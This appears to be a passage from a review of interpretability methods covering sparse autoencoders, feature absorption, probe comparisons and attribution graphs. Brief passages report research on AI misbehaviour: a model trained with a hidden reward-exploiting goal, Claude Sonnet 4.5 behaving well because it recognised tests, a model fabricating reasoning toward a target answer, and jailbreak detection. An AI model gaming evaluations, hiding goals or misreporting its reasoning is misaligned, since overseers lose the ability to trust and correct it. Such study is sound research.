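The penalty also makes activations too small. If a single feature has the value 1 and a direction of length 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's activation is 0.9 instead of 1. Newer designs control sparsity more directly. *TopK* SAEs keep only the k largest activations at each token, *BatchTopK* SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens, and *JumpReLU* SAEs set every activation below a learned threshold to zero.

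### Recovering known features

In ARENA's classroom version, students train an SAE on the toy network that packs five features into two dimensions. The SAE receives only the network's two hidden activations, so it has to learn the five directions from them.

A good solution for the pentagon of arrows of length 1 is easy to check by hand. Each latent's decoder direction is one of the arrows, its encoder weights are 1.45 times that arrow, and its bias is −0.45. When feature 1 has the value 1, its own latent gets 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. The two neighbouring latents get 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45, which is about zero, and the other two get a negative number, which ReLU sets to zero. The SAE therefore undoes the superposition, at least when only one feature is active and at full strength.

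Because students know the true directions, they can compare each one with the closest decoder direction. If no latent is close, the SAE has missed the feature. If two latents have nearly the same decoder direction, they are duplicates, and each may fire on only some of the feature's occurrences. A latent that never fires is *dead*, and ordinary training can't revive it because ReLU gives it a gradient of zero. Students fix this by *resampling*, which gives dead latents new weights during training. In the exercise, this eventually recovers all five features.

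Dead latents are common in large SAEs. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, and counted a latent as dead if it never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest SAE still had about 12 million live latents, and a few of the latents counted as dead may represent things too rare to occur in the sample.

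Researchers can also test other uses of SAEs on toy models, because the features are known. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of toy networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The two networks in a pair packed the same features into their neurons differently, so a neuron in one rarely had a good match in the other. With 16 or 32 neurons for 64 features, the latents of SAEs trained on the two networks matched much better than the neurons did. With 8 neurons they didn't, probably because the two networks had kept different features.

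Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use an SAE to count features. They take each latent's share of the total activation, pᵢ, and compute

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Five equally active latents give F = 5, or 2.5 features per neuron in the pentagon. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the known amount of superposition. However, it depends on the SAE finding the right features. If every latent had a duplicate that took half its activity, F would double.

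The classroom exercise makes recovering features look easier than it is. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance in the activations.

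They then made some features far more common than others, as in real text. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. All four still explained about 71% of the variance. At the frequencies they chose, the most common 7 to 9% of features account for 50 to 59% of all feature activity, which helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features in them.

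### Pretrained SAEs and Neuronpedia

Training an SAE on a real language model takes longer. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, and each took about 12 hours on a data-centre GPU. Students therefore usually download a trained one. SAELens, a Python library by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges and David Chanin, can train SAEs and load existing ones, including some for GPT-2 small. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's large public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with between 16,000 and a million latents per SAE. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models.

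Neuronpedia is a website where people can browse these latents. Each latent's page shows a proposed label and the texts that activate the latent most strongly. The labels usually come from *automated interpretation*, in which a language model reads some of the top examples and describes what they have in common. To score a label, a second model uses it to predict which other texts activate the latent. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, generated each label from up to 15 top examples and tested it on 100 other texts, half of which activated the latent.

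### Testing the label of one latent

Templeton and colleagues' work on a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet shows how much a label can change under testing. They first saw it fire on a Python function in which someone had written `rihgt` instead of `right`. "Typo" would be a reasonable label, so they looked for counterexamples:

| Text | Does the latent fire? | Label it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same mistake in C and Scheme | yes | "error in Python" |
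| "Turn rihgt" in an English sentence | no | "typo" |
| Dividing by zero, or passing invalid input to a function | yes | "typo in code" |

The final label was "errors in code" because "typo" included mistakes in English prose and left out division by zero.

The evidence so far is only about when the latent fires. To test its causal effect, Templeton and colleagues held the latent at −5 times its highest normal value, which goes further than an ordinary ablation. The model then predicted the output that the faulty code would have produced without the mistake. On correct code, holding the latent at three times its highest normal value made the model invent an error message. Changing a latent to change a model's behaviour is called *steering*. These results support the label, but they don't show how much the latent matters in ordinary text, where such extreme values never occur.

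People rarely check automated labels closely, and the labels can be too narrow. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a Gemma Scope latent labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". When they used it to decide whether a place is in Italy, it scored 0.989, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The latent clearly responds to Italian things in general. Its top examples may have been lists of Italian authors, in which case the label fits those examples but not the full range of what the latent responds to.

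Another reason not to rely on top examples is that latents become less specific as their activation weakens. The strongest activations of Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent nearly all occur on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occur on references to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. Students should therefore read a random sample from the full range of activation strengths. They also need to test the latent on texts that fit its label, because a list of activations can't show where the latent failed to fire.

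### Feature absorption

SAE latents systematically fail to fire in some cases where they should. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations made from four known features at right angles to each other. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then let feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, just as the word "short" always starts with S. Latent 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and latent 1's direction became a mixture of both features.

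The sparsity penalty causes this. When both features are present, two latents with activation 1 incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent whose direction is the sum of the two features, which has length √2, incurs a penalty of 1.41λ. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the lower penalty leads training to the misleading one. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*.

They found a clear example in Gemma Scope. Latent 6510 in one SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B looks like a detector for tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Another latent, 1085, fires on variants of "short". Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about the same amount of that direction.

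To check whether this affects the model's output, they asked Gemma for the word's first letter. Ablating latent 1085 weakened the correct answer much more than ablating any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, ablating it had almost no effect. A person who looked up latent 1085 on Neuronpedia would probably label it "short" without realizing that Gemma's spelling of the word depends on it.

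Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs identified first letters as well as an ordinary linear probe. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to flag behavior such as deception, because the latent misses cases that look arbitrary and seems to work on everything else.

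Chanin and colleagues distinguish absorption from *feature splitting*, in which a wider or sparser SAE replaces one latent with several more specific ones. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE has one latent for tokens that start with "l" and another for tokens that start with "L". Splitting is easier to handle than absorption because a student can find both latents and combine them.

### SAEs on random networks

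A high label score may also be weak evidence of what the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, then on copies of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had a language model label them, and tested whether a language model could use each label to recognise the tokens that activate the latent.

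In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. In a control, the trained model received a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, and scores fell to about chance. In the smallest models, random weights scored somewhat lower than trained ones, which fits an earlier finding that label scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

The latents differed more than the scores. Latents from random networks tended to fire on one word or a few, even in late layers, whereas those from trained networks fired on a wider range of tokens in deeper layers. A latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe and predict, so it gets a good score even when it reflects no learned computation.

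The labels can also make such latents look more sophisticated than they are. In one network with random weights, a latent's top examples were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its automated label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Students can avoid this mistake by reading the examples before the label.

Korznikov and colleagues took the opposite approach and kept the trained language model but randomised part of the SAE. They fixed either the decoder directions or the encoder weights at their random starting values and trained the rest:

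| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the best single latent at recognising a concept | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Success at editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

The rows use different SAE designs and sparsity levels, so values can only be compared within a row. The second row is the most damaging. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

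The paper's headline result is less convincing. It comes mostly from a third variant, in which each decoder direction could move as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. This variant nearly matched the fully trained SAE on everything, with a label score of 0.88 against 0.90. But that limit still lets a direction that starts at right angles to a feature turn until its cosine with the feature is 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The variant can therefore learn a good deal, and its success doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones. The two fully random variants are the fairer baseline, and they did clearly worse on two of the three measures in the table. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs as such.

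### Comparisons with simpler methods

If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, they should also help with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification problems, such as whether a headline made the front page. They compared a classifier that uses up to 128 SAE latents with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers that use the activations directly.

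Their comparison simulates having to choose a method before seeing the test data. For each problem, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its test score, first without SAEs among the options and then with them. With plenty of balanced data, they chose the SAE for 14 of the 113 problems, and adding SAEs lowered the average test score slightly. SAEs did not help on average with scarce or unbalanced data either. They compared the SAE directly with logistic regression when the training data had wrong labels or the type of text changed, and the SAE did worse on average.

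A latent for "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when the sentences were in French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

A weak baseline can make SAEs look more successful than they are. In one set of experiments, SAEs beat the baselines on 2.2% of problems when both used only the last token of each text. Letting the SAEs use their highest activations from anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use the whole text.

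Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025. They tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They held some jailbreaks out of the training data for testing. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the held-out jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse on the held-out jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

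A control experiment removed the restriction to a few latents by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe still did significantly worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had probably lost some of the relevant information.

The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, also citing other negative results, including those of AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering. The lesson for steering demonstrations is much the same as for probes. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the latent's label is correct. But an instruction in the prompt could probably have had the same effect, so it is no evidence that latents are the best way to control a model.

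### The case for SAEs

These comparisons all begin with a question and labelled examples, which is when a probe has the greatest advantage. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues used latents to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Their probes could have learned this difference instead of harmfulness.

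Kantamneni and colleagues got a similar result with a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT. The best latent for telling them apart fired mainly on punctuation, which led them to notice that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. They later reached the same conclusion by running the logistic regression classifier on other text and seeing where it responded most. That weakens the claim that SAEs are necessary for this kind of work. Still, they first found the problem through the latent, and a set of latents can suggest several explanations, while a single classifier gives one.

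The other argument is that the method works on a large commercial model. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer with fewer than 300 active latents per token. The Golden Gate Bridge latent also fired on text about the bridge in Chinese, Greek and Russian, and on pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. For 82% of randomly sampled latents, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so these latents were not just copies of neurons.

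Some of these latents also weaken the objection from random networks. One fires on the name of a function, such as `bar`, if the function adds two numbers, but not if it multiplies them. It even fires when `bar` only calls another function that does the adding. The word is the same in every case, so the latent must depend on what the model has computed from the code. Templeton and colleagues chose their examples, so most latents may be less sophisticated, but the best of them clearly reflect something the model has learned.

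### What a course can do with SAEs

The negative results make SAEs better teaching material in one respect, because students can repeat several of them cheaply:

1. Train an SAE on the five-feature toy network and count the missed, duplicated and dead latents.
2. Train one on four artificial features, make one feature depend on another, and look for absorption.
3. Label a Gemma Scope latent from its top examples on Neuronpedia, then write 20 new texts, including some in another language, and predict which ones will activate it.
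4. Train a logistic regression classifier for the same concept and compare the two on the new texts.
5. Train small SAEs on Pythia's final checkpoint and on step 0, before any training. Mix up their latents and try to guess which model each came from.

The third exercise is the most important for anyone who will use a feature browser, because it turns a feature's label into a testable prediction.

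ARENA split its SAE material in 2026, which makes it easier to teach comparisons between SAEs and other methods. In the older exercises, SAEs came at the end of a long sequence on superposition, and the first toy-model set was required preparation. The main SAE set is now next to the material on linear probes, the method that has most often outperformed SAEs.

A disadvantage of the split is that students can start on attribution graphs without having done the main SAE set, because McDougall recommends only the exercise on writing a transformer as preparation. The nodes of these graphs are latents, which people usually interpret by their labels, and a student who has never seen an inaccurate label is likely to trust them too much.

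## What it means for a finding to transfer to a larger model

A sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet works the same way as one for the five-feature toy network, but the features it finds are completely different. The method transfers and the features don't. "Transfer" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another:

| What might transfer | Example from a small model | What to check in the larger model |
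|---|---|---|
| A concept | superposition | Does the idea describe something that happens there? |
| A mechanism | a previous-token head feeding an induction head | Do corresponding parts carry out the same steps? |
| A method | activation patching | Does it still find the parts that matter, at an affordable cost? |
| A number | 26 heads for the indirect object task | Is the count similar? |

Numbers are the least likely to transfer. Even within GPT-2 small, the count of 26 depends on where Wang and colleagues set their cut-offs.

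The case for teaching on small models rests on three premises:

1. Models with similar architectures and training learn similar mechanisms.
2. Methods developed on small models keep working on larger ones.
3. The simple tasks that small models can do are representative of what people want to explain in large ones.

A course on small models can still be useful if a larger model doesn't share their mechanisms, because a student who knows how to patch activations can look for whatever mechanism the larger model has. Task difficulty matters more than it seems, because a method that works on simple tasks may never have been tested on the difficulties of harder ones.

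### How much recurs between copies of GPT-2

The smallest change anyone can make to a model is to train it again from different random starting weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five such copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. For each neuron in one copy, they searched the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. They then calculated

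excess correlation = average best match − average best match after a random rotation

The rotation mixes a layer's neurons while keeping the layer's information. Subtracting the second term therefore removes the similarity that two layers would show even if their individual neurons had nothing in common.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron *universal* if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. About 1.3% of neurons passed in both GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) and Pythia-160M, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The researchers suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT-2 small, so size can't be the whole explanation. GPT-2 small, the standard teaching model, seems to have an unusually high share of them.

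Most of the universal neurons are easy to interpret. Some respond to a single word, others to the position in the text or to a topic such as medicine. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that universal neurons appear early. More than 80% of them were still universal at the next stage examined, and ablating them raised the loss significantly.

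Requiring individual neurons to match is a strict test. Two models can also resemble each other in their outputs, the steps of their algorithms or the information they represent. Gurnee and colleagues found more agreement when they compared neurons' effects on the output. From about the middle of GPT-2 medium onwards, more and more neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years. In the final layers, neurons that lower such scores become much more common. This pattern appeared in all five copies of the model and in Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights.

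Other work has also found that large-scale structure is more consistent than detail. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how sensitive a small model's attention heads are to different kinds of token. The maps were very similar for models trained from four random starts, with some unexplained differences. Across Pythia sizes, too, the broad algorithm for the indirect object task was stable while individual heads changed roles.

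The first premise therefore holds better for coarse descriptions than for detailed ones, but it can fail for coarse ones too. For example, function vector heads matter more in larger models.

### Circuit analysis in a model with 70 billion weights

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested the second premise on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. They studied multiple-choice questions, which require a model to work out the right answer and then give its letter. Smaller Chinchilla models can't do this:

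| Weights | Accuracy, scored by letter | Accuracy, scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing gives 25% accuracy. The middle model has learned some of the answers but can't match them to letters. Lieberum and colleagues think this is probably because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, so a small model trained on more of them might be able to do it.

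Direct logit attribution, activation patching and attention plots all worked on the largest model. Of its 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. When Lieberum and colleagues copied the outputs of all 45 components from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's letter. These components cover only the last step of the task, so it means little to compare their share of the model's heads (0.6%) with the 18% in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit.

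The "correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. Lieberum and colleagues found that these heads attend to the letters themselves. This ruled out a mechanism that someone who had studied induction heads in small models might expect, in which the model labels each answer's text with its letter and then attends to the text. Other heads, called "content gatherers", first bring information from the right answer's text to the end of the prompt. Merullo and colleagues found heads with a similar role in the smaller GPT-2 medium, where they help to pick out an object's colour.

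It was harder to establish what information the correct letter heads use. Their queries and keys could be compressed to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions, and in the head with the largest direct effect, the keys for A, B, C and D formed a tetrahedron. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second item", and tested the guess by changing the prompts:

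| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introduction | The compressed heads work as before |
| Random letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | They recover only a third to a half of the loss |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 as labels | The whole model does badly, and these heads seem not to help |

The heads probably use both a letter's position in the list and its identity. Some results remained unexplained, such as why the two components with the largest direct effects mattered much less when patched individually.

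The methods found the important components in a much larger model but only partly explained what those components compute. The model's size may not be the reason, since the published explanation of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small is also incomplete, even though GPT-2 small is easier to experiment on.

### How to build an attribution graph

Lieberum and colleagues treated each MLP layer as a single component, which hides everything that happens inside it. Attribution graphs break these layers into smaller parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph for one prompt in four steps:

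1. Train a *transcoder*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reads an MLP layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output. In their *cross-layer* version, each latent can contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and all later ones.
2. Run the model on the prompt and replace its MLP layers with the active latents. Add an *error node* wherever the prediction differs from the real output. Hold the attention weights and the normalization scales at their values from this run.
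3. Draw the edges. Because everything else is fixed, the input to each latent is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of node s to node t is aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ adds up all the fixed paths from s to t.
4. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer.

Pruning has to count indirect influence. Let A be a table that gives each node's share of another node's total input, ignoring signs. The influence along paths of every length is then

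B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" node gets 0.5 of its input from "Dallas", and "say Austin" gets 0.4 of its input from "Texas" and 0.1 directly from "Dallas". The total influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, three times the direct edge alone.

With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour explained. That usually leaves hundreds of nodes, which people then sort by hand into groups with similar meanings.

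In ARENA's exercise, students compute the weights wₛₜ with backward passes before they switch to *circuit-tracer*, a library that displays the graph in a browser and lets them set latents to chosen values. The error nodes guarantee that the rebuilt model gives the same output as the original on the prompt, so this is no evidence that the two models compute it in the same way. To test that, students have to set a latent to a new value, which changes the original model's activations along the latent's direction, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

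Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely the rebuilt model matches the original. When they disturbed both models in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with every further layer. Their best transcoder for an 18-layer test model, run without error nodes or fixed attention, reproduced the original's top token on half of a set of moderately difficult prompts.

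### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, using 30 million latents. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated latents for Texas and then latents that promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, which the model used alongside the two-step route.

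Another graph showed the model planning a rhyme. After a line of verse ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the next line. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". The same kind of intervention at other tokens had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned rhymes in about half the poems they examined.

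"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" informally estimates that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases are all successes, and even in those, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Because the method fixes the attention weights, it can't explain why a head attends where it does. When Haiku answered "B" to a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer back to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model chose it. Lieberum and colleagues had made more progress on this step in Chinchilla with older methods. The graphs also miss the interesting part of induction. They show that the model predicts "Sally" after a second "Aunt" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the head attended to "Sally" because it followed the first "Aunt".

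### Later methods

In July 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published an extension that adds attention to the graphs. It splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of latents, one at the query's position and one at the key's. The amount of computation grows quickly, because about 100 active latents per token give 10,000 pairs for each head and each pair of positions. The extension confirmed some earlier guesses about Haiku and revealed new mechanisms. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) also centres its tracing method, ACC++, on why each head attends where it does.

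The *Jacobian lens* builds on the logit lens by applying a matrix before the unembedding. This matrix estimates how changes at an intermediate layer affect later ones, averaged over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the method by discarding groups of positions that add mostly noise. Their version more reliably reveals the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning, and it still needs only one matrix per layer. A student who understands the logit lens already knows most of what they need to use it.

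### Behaviour that GPT-2 small doesn't have

The third premise fails for much of what researchers now want to explain. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small only to continue text, so it lacks several kinds of behaviour that matter in current models.

Long written reasoning is one behavior that can't be studied in GPT-2 small, because the model produces no useful reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which Haiku, a larger model, started from a target answer and made up an intermediate step that would lead to it. Finding this required comparing Haiku's written reasoning with its activations.

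GPT-2 small also lacks a trained persona, because it was never trained to respond as a particular assistant the way chat models are. In a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of its reward system, latents for those biases were active in every conversation with the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant. Further training had apparently tied the hidden goal to the persona.

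GPT-2 small also doesn't recognize when someone is testing it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda described how Claude Sonnet 4.5 had appeared perfectly well behaved in Anthropic's tests, partly because it recognized them as tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from the model's activations. This seemed to make the model treat the tests as real. Nanda noted that such experiments had only recently become possible, because earlier models were much worse at recognizing tests.

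In 2026, ARENA added a chapter with exercises on reasoning models, personas and agents that test other models. The techniques often resemble those from the small-model exercises. For instance, students steer a persona by adding a vector to the residual stream, much as they do to flip a disc in Othello-GPT.

### Whether small models are unusually hard to interpret

A smaller network may not always be easier to understand. The January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes an attempt to explain very simple handwritten-digit classifiers, with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons, as a warm-up for language models. This was harder than the team expected. Dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, found features that looked like templates for different ways of writing each digit. The team couldn't tell whether the network used these templates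 or the method had just grouped similar images.

They noted that researchers had had more success with parts of larger networks. They speculated informally that small models might be "pathological in some way" and lack "crisp abstractions", or that superposition might be the explanation. The suggestion about small models applies to networks trained on real data, so it doesn't conflict with the success on modular addition, where the task has an exact mathematical structure for a network to learn.

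Lindsey and colleagues found that latents responding to the same concept in several languages were more common in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. This gives some indirect support to the idea that larger models may form more general concepts, which could make some of their mechanisms easier to describe, even though there are many more of them.

A model's age and architecture may affect whether a finding transfers as much as its size does. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits InceptionV1, an early image model that supplied some of the best-known examples of neurons with several unrelated meanings. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, raised the share to 99 to 100%. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, concludes that superposition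 was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of weights. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, courses that introduce superposition as the main obstacle are teaching students to solve a problem found mostly in older networks.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether single neurons in open-weight language models are useful for safety work. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results show that some neurons are useful, which is a weaker claim than Cammarata's. They are also compatible with the low share of universal neurons in GPT-2, because a neuron can have a clear role in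 one model without a counterpart in another.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

How much transfer matters depends on what interpretability is for. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. The team measures its progress with *proxy tasks*, objective tasks that researchers can attempt today and that resemble what they will eventually need to do. For example, a proxy task for stopping future models from noticing tests is to stop a current model from noticing them.

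Nanda's best argument is that researchers easily fool themselves without a task to validate their results. His team spent the first half of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, and he thinks it learned less from this than from practical tests, such as the comparison with linear probes on harmful requests. The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports his argument, since subtracting one vector was enough, without a full account of the model. Nanda still allows for work driven by curiosity, but only for about two weeks before looking for a task that could validate the result.

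The best argument for reverse engineering is that probes are limited. If a probe for deception finds nothing, the model may still deceive in a way nobody thought of, and only a nearly complete account of the model could rule that out. Lindsey and colleagues add that guessing the right hypothesis is often the hardest step and will get harder as models become more capable, so they want tools that make as few assumptions as possible. They report that when a graph works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes.

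Lindsey and colleagues also concede that their present method could easily miss the relevant computation, so finding no problem in a model would be only weak evidence that it is safe. The case for full reverse engineering therefore depends on methods that don't exist yet, while the pragmatic case depends on researchers continuing to think of the right questions. The two sides still agree on a good deal, since Nanda also values sparse autoencoders for suggesting unexpected explanations, and Lindsey and colleagues expect simpler methods to remain useful.

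In 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of a workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, around this disagreement (*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*). By the end of the year, Anthropic's team had moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, but now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. His reasons include the growing number of problems that models solve without writing down their reasoning, and the need to explain real incidents of misconduct.

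These reasons are about urgency and don't show that full reverse engineering is impossible, but they do limit what transfer can offer. To find out why a particular model attacked a real computer system, investigators have to examine that model. A mechanism found in another model, whatever its size, gives them at most a hypothesis to test.

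## Research habits that small models encourage

Students who move from small models to larger ones keep their research habits, whether or not the mechanisms they studied carry over. Some of these habits are good, such as testing a guess within the hour, which depends on models that run quickly. Others work in exercises, where someone has already checked that there is something to find, but cause errors in research, where nobody has. The evidence for these bad habits comes mostly from the design of the exercises, errors in published work and mentors' reports.

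### Choosing tasks because they are clean

Exercises work best on tasks with one right answer and a method a person could write down. Modular addition has an exact formula, and the indirect object task has two names to compare. Students who have succeeded only on such tasks may choose similar ones for their own projects.

In 2023 Stephen Casper, who set the puzzle about a secret rule for pairs of numbers, objected to methods that need a person to guess the algorithm first. He argued that people use neural networks for tasks they can't program, so these methods work only where nobody needs a network. He also complained that several well-known papers gave no reason for their choice of tasks.

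Reporting only the tasks that worked can hide failures. Suppose one task in ten has a tidy mechanism. A student who tries ten tasks has a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and writing up only that one would make tidy mechanisms look common. Students can avoid this by listing the candidate tasks before looking inside the model and reporting how each one turned out. Anthropic's estimate of how often its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight is useful because it also accounts for the failures.

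Casper objected to how much of the field's effort went into toy problems. He did not want them to disappear, and he thought the analysis of modular addition left little room for doubt. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, similarly recommends that researchers analyse problems that matter, instead of only using toy problems to illustrate a method in the hope that someone else will apply it.

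### Expecting a complete explanation

In the modular addition exercise, a few formulas can replace most of the neurons. A student who starts there may expect every analysis to leave nothing unexplained. Because of that expectation, some students working on language models spend weeks on a small unexplained remainder, and others describe a partial explanation as if it were complete.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, offer a way to state what is left over. They treat an explanation e as a simplified stand-in for the model, which should predict the answers to a chosen set of questions about it, such as what happens if someone ablates a certain head. The error of the explanation is then

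L(e) = average over the questions of the gap between the model's answer and e's prediction

The *residual risk* is the lowest error that any explanation of the chosen kind can reach. If it is high, searching harder won't help, because the student is considering the wrong kind of explanation. For example, GPT-2 small needs its MLP layers for the indirect object task, so an explanation that covers only attention heads probably has a high residual risk. The same explanation could still be good enough for a narrower question, such as which heads copy the name.

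Nanda now expects models to have some understandable structure that drives their important behaviour, plus a very long tail of minor rules and biases. If he is right, students need to decide beforehand how much an explanation must cover. He also advises beginners to try another approach after five hours without learning anything new, and to seriously consider another project after two days.

### Stopping at a convincing plot

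Many exercises end when the student's plot looks like the published one. Stopping there is sensible if the explanation is already known, but a new plot may fit several explanations equally well.

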